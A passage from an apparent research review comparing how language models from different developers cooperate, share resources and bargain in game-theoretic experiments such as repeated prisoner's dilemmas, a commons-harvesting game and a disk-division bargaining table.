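| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 played much like tit-for-tat, while Gemini 3 Flash almost never forgave a defection. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often with partners that had just defected. In the tenth and last round, when a partner can no longer retaliate, Gemini 3 Pro always defected, but Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. If these two played each other, they might cooperate for nine rounds, then have Gemini 3 Pro defect while Claude cooperates in the last.

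Results for such pairings are still predictions. Affonso ran full cross-play only for 16 mostly smaller models. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, once per combination. The models' overall cooperation rates therefore reflect play against different partners. This difference can hardly explain why GPT-5 Nano defected against partners that had just cooperated.

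Agents from two companies may also stop being compatible when one company updates its model. Among OpenAI's small models, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, while the newer GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time. Google's models changed in the opposite direction, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired recent models from different developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four social dilemmas, with instructions to maximise their own points. In the table, 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

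| Setting | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Single round | 7% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% |
| New partner each round, with a record of its past play | 32% |
| New partner each round, with its past partners' records too | 23% |
| Players can let a mediator choose for them | 70% |
| Players can sign contracts with payments | 80% |

These averages include each model's games with its own copies, so they are not cross-play scores. But they show that a mixed group can recover much of the gain from cooperation if partners stay together or can make binding agreements. The models cooperated far less when their partners kept changing, even though they could see how each new partner had behaved.

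Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to whichever models scored best. The payoff from repeated play with the same partner then rose from 59% to 99%. The mix had shifted towards models that cooperated with each other, while each model's behaviour stayed the same. This suggests that a few poor partners caused much of the original loss.

### Sharing a resource

The newest test uses a small game world instead of a payoff table. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) built versions of Clean Up and of an apple-harvesting game in which players must discover some of the rules. Five agents play together without communicating and keep notes from one trial to the next. They compared teams of five copies of one model with a mixed team of two closed models (Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol) and three with downloadable weights (Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash).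 Each team played five trials of up to 400 steps in each of three random worlds.

In the cleaning game, cleaning the river lets apples grow for everyone but earns no points itself. Claude kept cleaning in the mixed team, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any team made up of copies of a single model, except the all-Claude team. Claude earned far less in the mixed team than it did among its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

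In the harvesting game, the team of Claude copies kept its orchard alive much longer than the other teams did by waiting for apples to regrow, though never for a whole trial. In the mixed team, Claude soon stopped leaving apples to regrow and wrote in its notes, "Apples held back mostly go to others". The orchard disappeared as quickly as it did for the other models' own teams, and Claude's score fell to their level.

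This is the reverse of the prisoner's dilemma result, with one cooperator among four less cooperative partners. Conflicting conventions don't explain it, because the other four models also stripped the orchard early when they played with their own copies. One mixed team and three worlds are too few to show which partners mattered most or how many cooperators it would take to keep the orchard from being stripped.

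### Bargaining

Affonso's tests included a game in which two players each demand a share of a sum. Under the usual rules, both get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. In cross-play, the models' average demands were between 32% and 51%, so most were compatible on average. A model's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma did not predict its demand. But an equal split is the obvious answer in this game, so the result is weak evidence about bargains in which reasonable standards of fairness lead to different splits.

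The Bargaining Table, which Aharon and colleagues used, makes the division less obvious. The board has disks of different values, and each of two players assigns every disk to one player or the other. If they agree on a disk, the player they chose gets its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. Aharon and colleagues matched GPT-oss with choices that students had made in an earlier experiment. The average payoffs without advice on how to play were as follows.

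| Model | Students' payoff | Model's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 18.81 | 28.47 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 32.03 | 28.53 |

The larger model did about as well as a simple cooperative rule that gives each disk to the nearest player, which suggests that the model and the students both used distance as a focal point. The two models earned almost the same, but the students earned 13 points less with the smaller model than with the larger one. A developer who looked only at their own model's score would not have noticed the difference in the students' scores.
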